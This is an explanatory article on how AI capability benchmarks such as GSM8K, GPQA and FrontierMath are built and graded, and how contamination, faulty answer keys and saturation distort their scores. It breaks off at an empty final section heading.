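# How capability benchmarks for AI are built, and how contamination, grading errors and saturation distort their scores

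## What a capability benchmark is and how its score can mislead

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed way of grading them, that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. The system is now nearly always a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large amount of existing text. The result is usually a single percentage, which developers publish when they release a model. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 documents that the major developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025.

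Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern, in which someone publishes a test on which the best models score below 50% and scores then rise. At around 90 or 95%, researchers conclude that the remaining errors are mostly due to faults in the test, and they move on to a harder one. Standard benchmarks moved in this way from grade-school math in 2021 to graduate science questions in 2023, and then to research mathematics.

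Problems at any stage of this process can make the percentage misleading. The model may have seen the questions during training, or the recorded answer to a question may be wrong. On a short test, a gap between two models' scores may be due to chance. Following a single question through the whole process helps show where these problems arise.

### From question to score

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one of them, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of the people drink three sodas each, two drink four each, and one drinks five. The solver has to work out how many sodas are left.

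*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark whose problems people wrote from scratch. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a worked solution and a final number. A single question or task in a benchmark is called an item, and here the final number is the item's answer key. As a check, the researchers compared the answers that different workers gave to the same item. They then set aside about 1,000 items for testing and released the rest for training.

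The item then goes to the harness, the software that gives the model tools, sets its budget and collects its answer. In the usual GSM8K setup, the harness puts five solved examples before the question, sends the whole text to the model, and takes the last number in the response as the answer. If that number matches the answer key, the item counts as solved. The score is the share of items solved.

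The number of tokens (fragments of words) and attempts a model is allowed can affect its score considerably. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, found that the standard limit of 256 tokens cut some models off in the middle of their working, and raised it to 1,000. Cobbe and colleagues gave a model either one guess or a hundred at each item, and in the second case counted the item as solved if any guess was right. Researchers now call this measure pass@k, the share of items solved in at least one of k attempts. A high pass@100 means that for most items at least one of the hundred answers is right, but it doesn't show that the model can identify which one.

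The layout of the prompt alone can greatly change a model's score. Zhang and colleagues found that a small model, deepseek-math-7b-rl, scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 76.0% with a prompt that used different examples and a different phrase for announcing the answer. Much of the difference is probably due to the harness marking correct numbers as wrong when they appear in an unexpected format.

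Some items have too many acceptable answers for a key. For these the makers write a verifier, a program that checks whether a submitted answer meets the item's requirements, for instance by running submitted code. (The verifiers in the title of Cobbe and colleagues' paper are something else, models that rank candidate solutions.)

The answer key for the problem about Tina's sodas gives 11 left over, but the correct answer is 14, because her guests drank 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36. The worked solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. This problem is one of only three examples that Cobbe and colleagues printed at the front of their paper.

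### How hard is an item?

Benchmark developers also have to show that their items are difficult, and for whom. They can ask specialists to rate the difficulty, test people on the items, or run existing models on them.

Ratings are opinions, but they are the cheapest option, and often the only one for research-level work, because few people could sit the test. The estimate of expert performance on MMLU, a widely used test of 57 school, university and professional subjects, also rests partly on guesswork. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) put it at 89.8%, but no expert sat the test. They used the 95th-percentile score of candidates in the real exams behind the questions, and where they had no such score they made what they call "an educated guess". Their figure for ordinary people, 34.5%, came from attempts by online workers.

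Benchmark makers can run models on candidate questions and keep only the ones the models fail. This is quick and guarantees a low starting score, and Humanity's Last Exam was built this way. However, the method can also keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong.

GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") is the standard example of a benchmark whose questions were also tested on people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-way multiple-choice questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. The makers wanted questions that a clever outsider could not answer with a search engine, so they had two further experts and three skilled non-experts try each one. The experts got 65% right, while the non-experts got 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, even though they had free use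 of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

*Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, an NYU blog post by one of the benchmark's makers, examines the 35% of cases where the experts disagreed with the benchmark's answers. The team read all the experts' responses and found that the expert had admitted a mistake in a quarter of these cases. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate from 65% to 74%. The remaining 26% includes both bad questions and mistakes the experts didn't acknowledge, but these figures don't show how many there are of each. More checking would have helped, but the benchmark had already cost some $120,000, with each question taking roughly two hours of expert time at nearly $100 an hour.

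Most published GPQA scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question was included if two experts agreed with its key, or if one agreed and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. It is therefore unsound to compare a model's Diamond score with the experts' 65% accuracy, as is often done. *All evaluations*, a listing by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, gives 65% as the experts' score on Diamond, but according to the NYU post that figure is for the whole collection before any filtering. Because of how the Diamond questions were chosen, those same experts were almost bound to be right on them. A new pair of experts would presumably score lower than that but above 65%, so a score of 70% on Diamond does not by itself show that a model has overtaken the specialists.

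### Contamination

Contamination is a model's exposure, in training or during the test, to a benchmark's items or their answers. It is hard to avoid because developers train models on text copied from the web, where benchmark items also appear. Some items were online before the benchmark was built. Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for medical and graduate-school examinations. New benchmarks soon appear online too. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how copies spread through code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets until a developer can no longer reliably keep them out of training data.

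A developer can search the training text for long runs of words that also appear in the test and delete the matches, which Zhang and colleagues describe as common practice. This method catches little besides verbatim copies. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from reworded ones and describes translated copies as even harder to find. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports experiments in which even masked or otherwise distorted test items raised scores almost as much as clean ones. Outsiders cannot search for copies in the training data of closed models because, as *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes, the developers do not disclose it.

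One way around this is to take a model whose training text ends on a known date and compare its scores on competition problems from before and after that date. A lower score on the newer problems suggests that memorization helped with the older ones, though it may also mean that the newer contest was harder.

A new benchmark written to match the old one's difficulty deals with that objection, and the best worked-out example is GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI created it in 2024 as a new version of GSM8K. Hired writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of the same kind, without help from any language model. Reviewers checked each problem, other workers solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed these checks. The team then removed some more so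 that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, leaving 1,205.

Comparing scores on GSM8K and the new set is informative only if the two are equally hard, so the team matched the number of solution steps and checked the difficulty in other ways. Paid participants who were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. Fourteen people working for 15 minutes solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two old models, chosen because their training data predated GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets. If anything, the new set is slightly easier, so a lower score on it needs an explanation other than difficulty.

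Many models did score lower, as this selection from the results of Zhang and colleagues shows.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

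Smaller models lost up to eight points, while the strongest models at the time lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues think this is more likely because a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. They doubt that the strongest models' developers had filtered the training text more carefully, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family that showed no loss, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one model. Even the models with large losses solved many problems they could not have seen.

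To test whether the gaps came from memorised test items, the team measured how probable the GSM8K test text was under each model. They added up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each successive token and divided by the number of characters. A model trained on a text should give it a higher probability. Models with higher values did tend to have bigger gaps, with a correlation figure of 0.36, which the paper's abstract calls an r² and its body calls a rank correlation. The two rankings share 36% of their variation if the abstract is right and about 13% if the body is, so most of the variation in the gaps remains unexplained. Some models also break the pattern. Math-Shepherd had the second-largest gap in the table but gave the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave it a high probability but had hardly any gap, and their makers, who published the training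 data, had found only a handful of GSM8K items in it. So a developer can inflate a score without copying any test items, for instance by training on home-made problems in the same style or by keeping whichever version of the model does best on the benchmark.

Scale AI kept GSM1k private as a held-out set, meaning items kept from the models' developers so that they can reveal whether a model was trained on the public ones. The secrecy was never complete, because testing a commercial model meant sending its owner the questions, so the team held back a few more items that nobody had used. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, and once it is public, models can be trained on it too.

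The GSM1k results describe models from 2024, and the likelihood analysis has held up less well since then than the twin test. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* cites evidence from 2025 that likelihood signals may become much less informative at the scale of real training runs. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* reports that the likelihoods of seen and unseen texts are now hard to tell apart in modern models, and *Beyond the Black Box* adds that the later stages of training, in which developers reward a model for good responses, erase the traces of contamination. Fresh items are therefore the most dependable test, but they need continued funding.

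### Label errors

The problem about Tina's sodas has a label error, a fault in a question or its answer key that causes a right answer to be marked wrong or a wrong one to be marked right. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious faults. Vendrow and colleagues rechecked a sample of 300 and found a higher rate. They give it as 5% in their text, but their table lists 26 questions removed and one answer key corrected, which is 9% of the sample.

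Several models attempted every question in fifteen benchmarks, and a person inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. Some answer keys were wrong. Other questions contradicted themselves (ten cattle stalls in one sentence, twenty in the next), allowed several readings, or lacked the equations they referred to. One reading test contained the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" because a worker had replaced "is" with "isn't" in a sensible question. This method misses a faulty question if all the models agree with its key, so the counts of faulty questions are lower bounds. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 16 more bad questions that this clean-up had missed. That study used a statistic to flag questions whose pattern of right and wrong responses across models fits poorly with the rest of the test, and an expert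 then read the flagged ones. It also counts grading faults, in which the question and key are sound but the response is marked incorrectly.

The effect on a score is simple to write down. Let *e* be the share of faulty items, *p* the true solve rate, meaning the share of sound items that the model solves, and *g* the chance that its response matches a faulty key. Then

observed score = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eg*.

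Suppose that 40% of the items are faulty, that the model solves 90% of the sound ones, and that it never matches a faulty key. With *e* = 0.4, *p* = 0.9 and *g* = 0, the observed score is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, far below the 90% the model achieves on the items that can be solved. Benchmarks written by specialists also contain faulty items, as the 2026 audit of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, showed.

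Setting *p* to 1 gives the attainable maximum, 1 − *e*(1 − *g*), which is the highest score a perfect solver could get. For example, *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), which tests knowledge of British public-health guidance, reviewed 800 of its questions by hand and judged 5.5% of them invalid, usually because two of the options were equally good. A model that picks between two good options matches the key about half the time, so *g* is near 0.5 and the maximum is 0.945 + 0.0275, or about 97%.

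On harder tests, *g* can rise with ability. The NYU post discusses a GPQA question on quantum computing that contains a wrong coefficient, but a physicist could still reach the intended answer by ruling out the other options. The post concludes that above the point of expert agreement, a rising score increasingly reflects skill at guessing what the question writer had in mind. It estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound, with the true share probably near the top of that range. Later model scores have narrowed the range. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page by a company that tests models, lists the top model at 95.45% on 1 September 2026. By the formula, *e*(1 − *g*) can then be no more than 0.0455. Either fewer than one Diamond question in twenty is faulty, or models have become good at matching faulty keys.

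### Saturation and chance

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the attainable maximum that it no longer separates models. This happened to MMLU. In 2020, the largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, scored 43.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought their test was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". By early 2025, as Vendrow and colleagues record, the best models had passed 90%. Faulty questions accounted for part of the remaining gap. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) documents such questions throughout the test, some of which carried over into MMLU-Pro, the test's intended successor. Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57% of the questions examined.

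How large a gap between two scores has to be before it means anything depends on the number of items. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* items, and the items are a random draw from all the questions the makers might have written, the standard error of the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

A model that solves 15 of 48 items scores 31%, with a standard error of √(0.3125 × 0.6875/48) = 0.067, or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 18% to 44%. For two models with scores in this region, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, over 9 points, so a ten-point lead could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models item by item on the same questions usually reduces this error somewhat. On MMLU's 14,079 test questions, a score of 90% has a standard error of only a quarter of a point. Chance has little effect there, and the ranking of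 the top models is uncertain mainly because of faulty answer keys.

The top scores on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, are too close together to rank the models reliably. The top three models on the Vals AI page scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The first and third are 0.75 points apart, or about one and a half questions, while the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, or three questions. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

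Akhtar and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into an index. They divide the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models by the standard error of that gap, call the result *R*, and compute exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. They class a score of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of 60 benchmarks reached it. Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to score higher.

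The figure of 29 deserves some caution. By default, the index replaces *n*, the number of questions, with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, so 198 questions count as 14. This inflates the standard errors and therefore the index. For the three GPQA scores above, the index is 0.99 by default and 0.89 with the ordinary formula. In the paper's own test of the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a cluster of equally poor models can register as saturation.

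The study also found that benchmarks with hidden test items were no less saturated than public ones. The evidence is weak, since only four of the 60 benchmarks had hidden items, but the result is what one would expect. Hiding the items helps prevent contamination, but models can still get better at the subject.

Models can saturate a test without mastering its contents. After Vendrow and colleagues removed the bad questions from their fifteen benchmarks, models still made real mistakes on most of them. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time. Those were models of January 2025, but the problem hasn't entirely disappeared. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions a GSM8K problem, something of a trick question, that the much stronger GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got wrong in May 2026.

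Epoch AI's essay is mainly about what to build now that GPQA and similar benchmarks are saturated. It says the older benchmarks used text-only tasks that were easy to grade and that human experts could do within hours. It recommends dropping at least one of these conditions, for example by adding pictures, setting much longer tasks, or having professionals judge the output as they judge one another's work. The last condition to drop is that some human can do the task. In mathematics, dropping it need not make grading harder, because a program can check proposed solutions to some unsolved problems.

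## FrontierMath: how the problems were written, reviewed and sorted into tiers

By November 2024 the best models scored over 90% on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, so both tests were saturated. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, then released FrontierMath, a collection of new problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians had contributed and that none of the six models they tried had solved more than 2% of the problems. OpenAI paid for the work. The collection grew from 119 problems to 300 by February 2025, and a harder set of 50 followed in June. Epoch AI has published twelve problems and keeps the rest private.

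### Requirements on a problem

Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have met it in training.

Each problem needed an answer that a program could check. Many answers are whole numbers. Others are matrices or algebraic expressions, which the verifier handles with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. If a problem has many acceptable answers, such as any graph with certain properties, its author supplies a custom verifier. The need for a checkable answer excludes most of what mathematicians write, because a simple program cannot grade a proof in ordinary prose.

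Problem writers also had to make their problems "guessproof", meaning that a solver should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics. This keeps *g*, the chance of matching a faulty key, close to zero, so the highest attainable score is about 1 − *e*.

Problem writers varied in how seriously they took this last requirement. In a comment on Matolcsi's *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), one contributor wrote that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". He had treated the requirement as a critical constraint, but another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, said he had not fully absorbed it.

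### One problem from statement to verifier

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives five public examples with full solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The second easiest concerns four 1000 × 1000 matrices of complex numbers, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each of which is its own inverse. Some pairs commute, meaning the order of multiplication makes no difference. Others satisfy *AᵢAⱼAᵢ*⁻¹*Aⱼ*⁻¹ = *AⱼAᵢ*, a rule that applies when 3*j* − *i* is a positive multiple of 5. The solver must find how many different sets of four matrices meet these conditions, counting two sets as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other.

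The solution starts by listing the pairs for which 3*j* − *i* is a positive multiple of 5, which are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3). If the matrices are ordered 1, 2, 4, 3, neighbours obey the special rule and all other pairs commute. Because each matrix is its own inverse, the special rule amounts to (*AᵢAⱼ*)³ = *I*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

These rules also describe the four ways of swapping two neighbours in a row of five objects. Doing a swap twice changes nothing, swaps with no object in common can be done in either order, and doing one swap and then an overlapping one, three times over, restores the original order. The four matrices therefore behave like the four swaps, and their products represent all 120 rearrangements of the five objects.

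Standard theory then does most of the work. Any such representation splits, in essentially one way, into indivisible blocks, and for five objects there are seven kinds of block, of sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. What remains is a problem about making change: in how many ways can one make up 1,000 from two kinds of coin worth 1, two worth 4, two worth 5 and one worth 6? The count is the coefficient of *t*¹⁰⁰⁰ in

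1 / ((1 − *t*)²(1 − *t*⁴)²(1 − *t*⁵)²(1 − *t*⁶)),

and a few lines of code give 625,243,878,951.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a model submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns its answer, here a whole number. The harness runs the function for up to 30 seconds, and the verifier compares the result with the key. The model earns one point for a match and none otherwise. Before submitting, it can reason and run Python code within a limit of one million tokens, but the harness forces it to submit after 660,000 tokens.

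Nobody will get a twelve-digit number right by luck, but a model that guesses the link with rearrangements and never checks it gets the same point as one that proves it.

The published statement also has a fault if read strictly. It applies the rules to every ordered pair, and the pair (2, 1) gives 3 × 1 − 2 = 1, which is not a multiple of 5, so *A*₂ and *A*₁ must commute. Combined with the special rule for (1, 2), this forces *A*₁ and *A*₂ to be equal. The same argument applies to the other two special pairs, so all four matrices are identical and the answer falls to 1,001. The published solution makes clear that the author meant each pair of matrices to obey only one of the rules. Most solvers would probably guess this, but one who followed the text literally would be marked wrong.

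### Peer review and the first estimate of errors

Authors submitted each problem with its answer, a detailed solution and, where necessary, a verifier. According to *FrontierMath*, a systems-analysis.ru article summarising Epoch AI's technical paper, another mathematician then reviewed the problem blind, checking that the answer was correct and unique, that the statement was clear and original, and that the verifier worked. The author then revised the problem. Solving every problem afresh, as GPQA's experts did with their questions, would have taken specialists days for each of the harder ones.

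To test this process, Epoch AI gave a random subsample of problems a second review. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that about 1 problem in 20 had an error that needed correcting, and that other major benchmarks had similar rates. According to the systems-analysis.ru article, the second reviewers found two wrong answers in a sample of 35 problems, along with six statements with missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. The wrong answers alone give an error rate of 5.7%, which is consistent with the published figure. If missing assumptions also count as errors, the rate is as high as 8 in 35, or 23%.

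The sample was also very small. With two wrong answers in 35, a 95% interval for the error rate runs from under 1% to about 19%. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI gave its original estimate as 7%, and an audit in 2026 led to changes in 42% of the problems. Chance cannot explain a difference that large, so the second reviewers must have missed many faults or counted fewer things as errors than the later auditors did.

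Several of the public examples were faulty as well, which outsiders could discover only because these problems were public. The hardest of the five, a problem about prime numbers, defined a proportion by dividing the size of a probably infinite set by a finite number. Matolcsi noticed this within five minutes, when the problem had been online for four months. The problem's author agreed that the formula was nonsense, but he had heard of models reaching approximately correct answers, so they had apparently used the definition he intended. Three readers found errors in the code and solution for another example. Epoch AI corrected the statement of one more public problem in January 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Several models had been answering the misprinted version correctly, but their answer did not match the key.

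### Difficulty ratings and tiers

Authors rated their problems for background, creativity and execution, and reviewers checked the ratings. The background scale runs from 1 for high-school mathematics to 5 for the knowledge of an active researcher. The creativity rating estimates the time a suitable expert would need to find the central idea, and the execution rating covers the further work of carrying it through. Epoch AI then sorted the problems into three tiers, which it describes as an "all-things-considered difficulty assessment".

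| Tier | Level | Expected human effort | Share of Tiers 1–3, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advanced undergraduate or hard competition | Several hours for a strong mathematician | 20% |
| 2 | Graduate | About a day or more for a specialist | 40% |
| 3 | Early research | Several days for a specialist or advanced doctoral student | 40% |
| 4 | Research | Days to weeks for professional researchers | Separate set of 50 |

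The times are estimates, because nobody timed specialists working on the problems. The mix of tiers also changed as the collection grew. In November 2024, Tiers 1, 2 and 3 made up 25%, 50% and 25% of the problems, so the finished set has a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the versions on which developers first reported scores.

### How Epoch AI commissioned Tier 4

By April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems, and Elliot Glazer, the mathematician in charge of FrontierMath, turned to a fourth tier. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that contributors earned $7,500 for each problem o4-mini failed to solve. They signed a nondisclosure agreement and discussed their problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn from it.

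To finish the set, about thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley on 17 and 18 May 2025. Epoch AI expected each to bring a problem that tested a particular technique from their own research. They worked in groups of six with colleagues from neighbouring fields to make the problems harder for current models. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five judges, one each for topology, analysis, number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry. The judges awarded a prize for the best problem, based on its originality, the depth of its solution and how long they expected it to resist AI. By the end of the weekend, the mathematicians had produced ten problems that o4-mini could not solve.

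Writing the problems was harder than some had expected. Ken Ono, a number theorist and one of the judges, gave the model a question that he thought experts would recognise as open and that would suit a good doctoral student. The model spent two minutes on the literature, worked through a simpler version and produced a correct answer in about ten minutes.

Problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were rated by how hard they would be for people, but a Tier 4 problem also had to be one that a particular model failed to solve. As with Humanity's Last Exam, selecting problems this way lowers the first scores and can let wrong answer keys through.

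### What mathematicians expected

Epoch AI showed some of the research-level problems to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, solving them without a real expert in the area would require a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw, and thought they were at a different level from International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, which are set for the leading contest for school students.

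Gowers added that none of the questions he looked at were really in his area. His reaction is good evidence that the questions need specialised knowledge, but weaker evidence of how hard they are for someone who has that knowledge. Language models are trained on a far wider range of text than any mathematician has read, so a problem that is hard mainly because few people know the right theorem may not be hard for them.

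In interviews with Epoch AI, Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do mathematical research unassisted within three or four years, and Richard Borcherds, another Fields medalist, guessed that it would overtake human researchers in about ten. One reason for their caution was that a specialised topic may have only a dozen relevant papers for a model to learn from.

On FrontierMath, at least, progress was much faster than Tao's remark suggested. Within a year, a model working without a human semi-expert solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in a single run. By July 2026, according to the systems-analysis.ru article, the best models scored in the high eighties on a corrected version of the benchmark.

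### The human competition

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition the organization ran at MIT, in which about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the web and write code, but they could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team.

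The organisers wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, so they chose problems that needed less background or suited the participants. Seven were "general" problems from Tiers 1 and 2, within reach of a bright undergraduate. The other sixteen were "advanced" problems from Tier 3, in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Teams earned two points for each advanced problem and one for each general problem, plus one point for each area in which they solved at least one problem. The winners received $1,000.

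Most teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, and the average was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved 22%, or 5 of the 23. Its lead over the average team was about three percentage points, which is less than one problem. The standard error of its score is about nine points, so the competition cannot show which was better. Together, the teams solved eight problems (35%), including all five that o4-mini solved.

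Both human figures need adjusting. None of the eight teams had an expert in all four advanced areas, so the average is probably too low for a fully staffed team. The combined figure allows people up to eight attempts at each problem, much like pass@8, while the model had one. Epoch AI put the fair figure for these problems at 20 to 30%.

Epoch AI then estimated a human score for the whole benchmark. Tier 3 made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full set. Reweighting the results by tier raised the team average to about 30% and the combined score to 52%, and Epoch AI based its suggested human baseline of 30 to 50% on these figures. But the same reweighting gives about 37% for o4-mini, which actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. The easier competition problems were probably easier than is typical for their tiers. If that helped people as much as it helped the model, the human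 figures should also be roughly halved, to about 15% and 27%. This correction is crude, but it shows that the published range has little support.

The teams also had little time. Even if the members of a five-person team had split up the problems and worked separately, they would have had about one person-hour for each, while the tier descriptions call for days of work on most of them. A low score under these conditions is weak evidence of what a specialist could do in a week. But the result also casts some doubt on the time estimates. The teams solved eight different problems, and only seven of the 23 were outside Tier 3, so at least one team solved a Tier 3 problem in an afternoon.

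### Did models find the same problems hard?

Models' scores fall from one tier to the next. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found that the model solved about half of the Tier 1 problems and a smaller share of each later tier. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, as did the pooled results of 127 runs of various models up to October 2025. Across those runs, 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were solved at least once.

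Earlier results for o3-mini are less clear. OpenAI reported that the model solved over 32% of all the problems and over 28% of those in Tier 3, a small difference. In its own run, at a lower setting, Epoch AI found a much higher solve rate in Tier 1 than in the tiers above. The two runs used different harnesses and different versions of the collection, and only Epoch AI's result matches the pattern in later results.

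The separate ratings predict much less than the tiers do. Epoch AI correlated them with Deep Think's success on 338 private problems.

| Author's rating | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Background | −0.22 |
| Precision of execution | −0.24 |
| Creativity | −0.09 |

Squaring these correlations shows that the background rating accounts for about 5% of the variation, precision for 6% and creativity for under 1%. The correlation for creativity could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.07). The correlations are weak partly because the models' results vary from run to run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six Tier 4 problems, but only four problems were solved in both runs.

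The sets of problems that different models solve match one another better than they match the authors' difficulty ratings. Epoch AI sorted its pooled runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two groups. ChatGPT Agent alone solved 14 of the other 25. Epoch AI suggested that the agent's web search tool was the reason, which would fit the idea that these problems are hard largely because they require obscure knowledge. However, Deep Think could also search the web, and its single run added only two.

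Epoch AI explains the weak creativity rating by saying that solvers can use knowledge in place of invention. A solver who knows the right formula doesn't have to derive it, and problem writers cannot always tell what is already in print. One contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on appeared nowhere in the literature, until a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

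The gap between Tier 4 and the rest has narrowed as models have improved.

| Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (corrected version) | 89% | 83% |
| Claude Fable 5 (corrected version) | 87.0% | 87.8% |

Claude Fable 5 did as well on the problems that might take researchers weeks as on the rest. The corrections changed both sets of problems, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. Each Tier 4 problem is also now worth more than two points. Still, the tiers are no longer much help in predicting which problems the strongest models will fail.

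### How the models reached their answers

A verifier checks only the final answer, so Epoch AI asked mathematicians to read the working. In 2025, fourteen of them examined 29 o3-mini attempts that OpenAI had supplied. Thirteen attempts reached the right answer. Most of these were proper solutions, but in a substantial minority the model guessed part of what it was supposed to work out. In one case, it formed a correct conjecture and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove it.

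The model's knowledge impressed the reviewers much more than its originality did. One compared it to a keen graduate student who has read a lot without absorbing it. Another, a specialist in combinatorics, said it tried a few favourite ideas and made no real progress after that.

Matolcsi thought the format was partly to blame. He had helped select problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. In early 2025 o3-mini solved up to a third of FrontierMath in OpenAI's tests, but in Matolcsi's own trials it did worse on Hungarian school problems that required proofs than he had in ninth grade. Models soon improved at proofs, and that summer several reached the gold-medal standard at the IMO. But his observation still explains why a FrontierMath score was a poor guide to a model's other abilities. Glazer, for example, had expected OpenAI's o3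 to win gold easily after it scored 25%.

Mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems have also commented on solutions by later models. Jonathan Novak found that Deep Think had solved his problem, on limits of random matrices, exactly as he had intended. He also described it as one of a fairly large class of problems that can all be solved with essentially the same argument, which makes it less surprising that a model trained on much of the literature could solve it.

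Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* collects reactions from January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems. Ono reviewed the solution to his problem favourably overall, but thought its written explanation lacked rigour. Dan Romik, another number theorist, was impressed by the solution to his. Joel Hass, a low-dimensional topologist, responded with a harder version of his problem, which the model also solved. Jay Pantone had written two problems in analytic combinatorics, which uses calculus to count things. He judged both solutions valid, but they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended.

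A shortcut of this sort appears in Epoch AI's report on Deep Think. One public problem depends on a formula from a 2020 paper. When the model did not recall the formula, it calculated the quantity for small cases, found the pattern and extrapolated. Authors are supposed to design their problems to resist this method, but Pantone's experience suggests that even a specialist may not foresee every way to find an answer numerically.

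Specialists also find it hard to predict which problems will require originality. Romik gave Deep Think two problems he had written in the style of Tier 4. The model solved one by recognising which known techniques applied, but failed on the other, which he thought needed more original thinking. To his amazement, the much older o3-mini had solved that second problem.

One of the problems still unsolved in January 2026 involved a plausible but false assumption, which its author thought models were adopting without trying to prove it. He had met the same question in his own research and learned that the truth was more subtle only when he had to look for a proof. If a verifier checks only the final answer, a model that skips the proof loses the point when its guess is false, as in this case, but still gets it when the guess is true, as o3-mini's conjecture was.

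## FrontierMath: the funder's access and the disputed early scores

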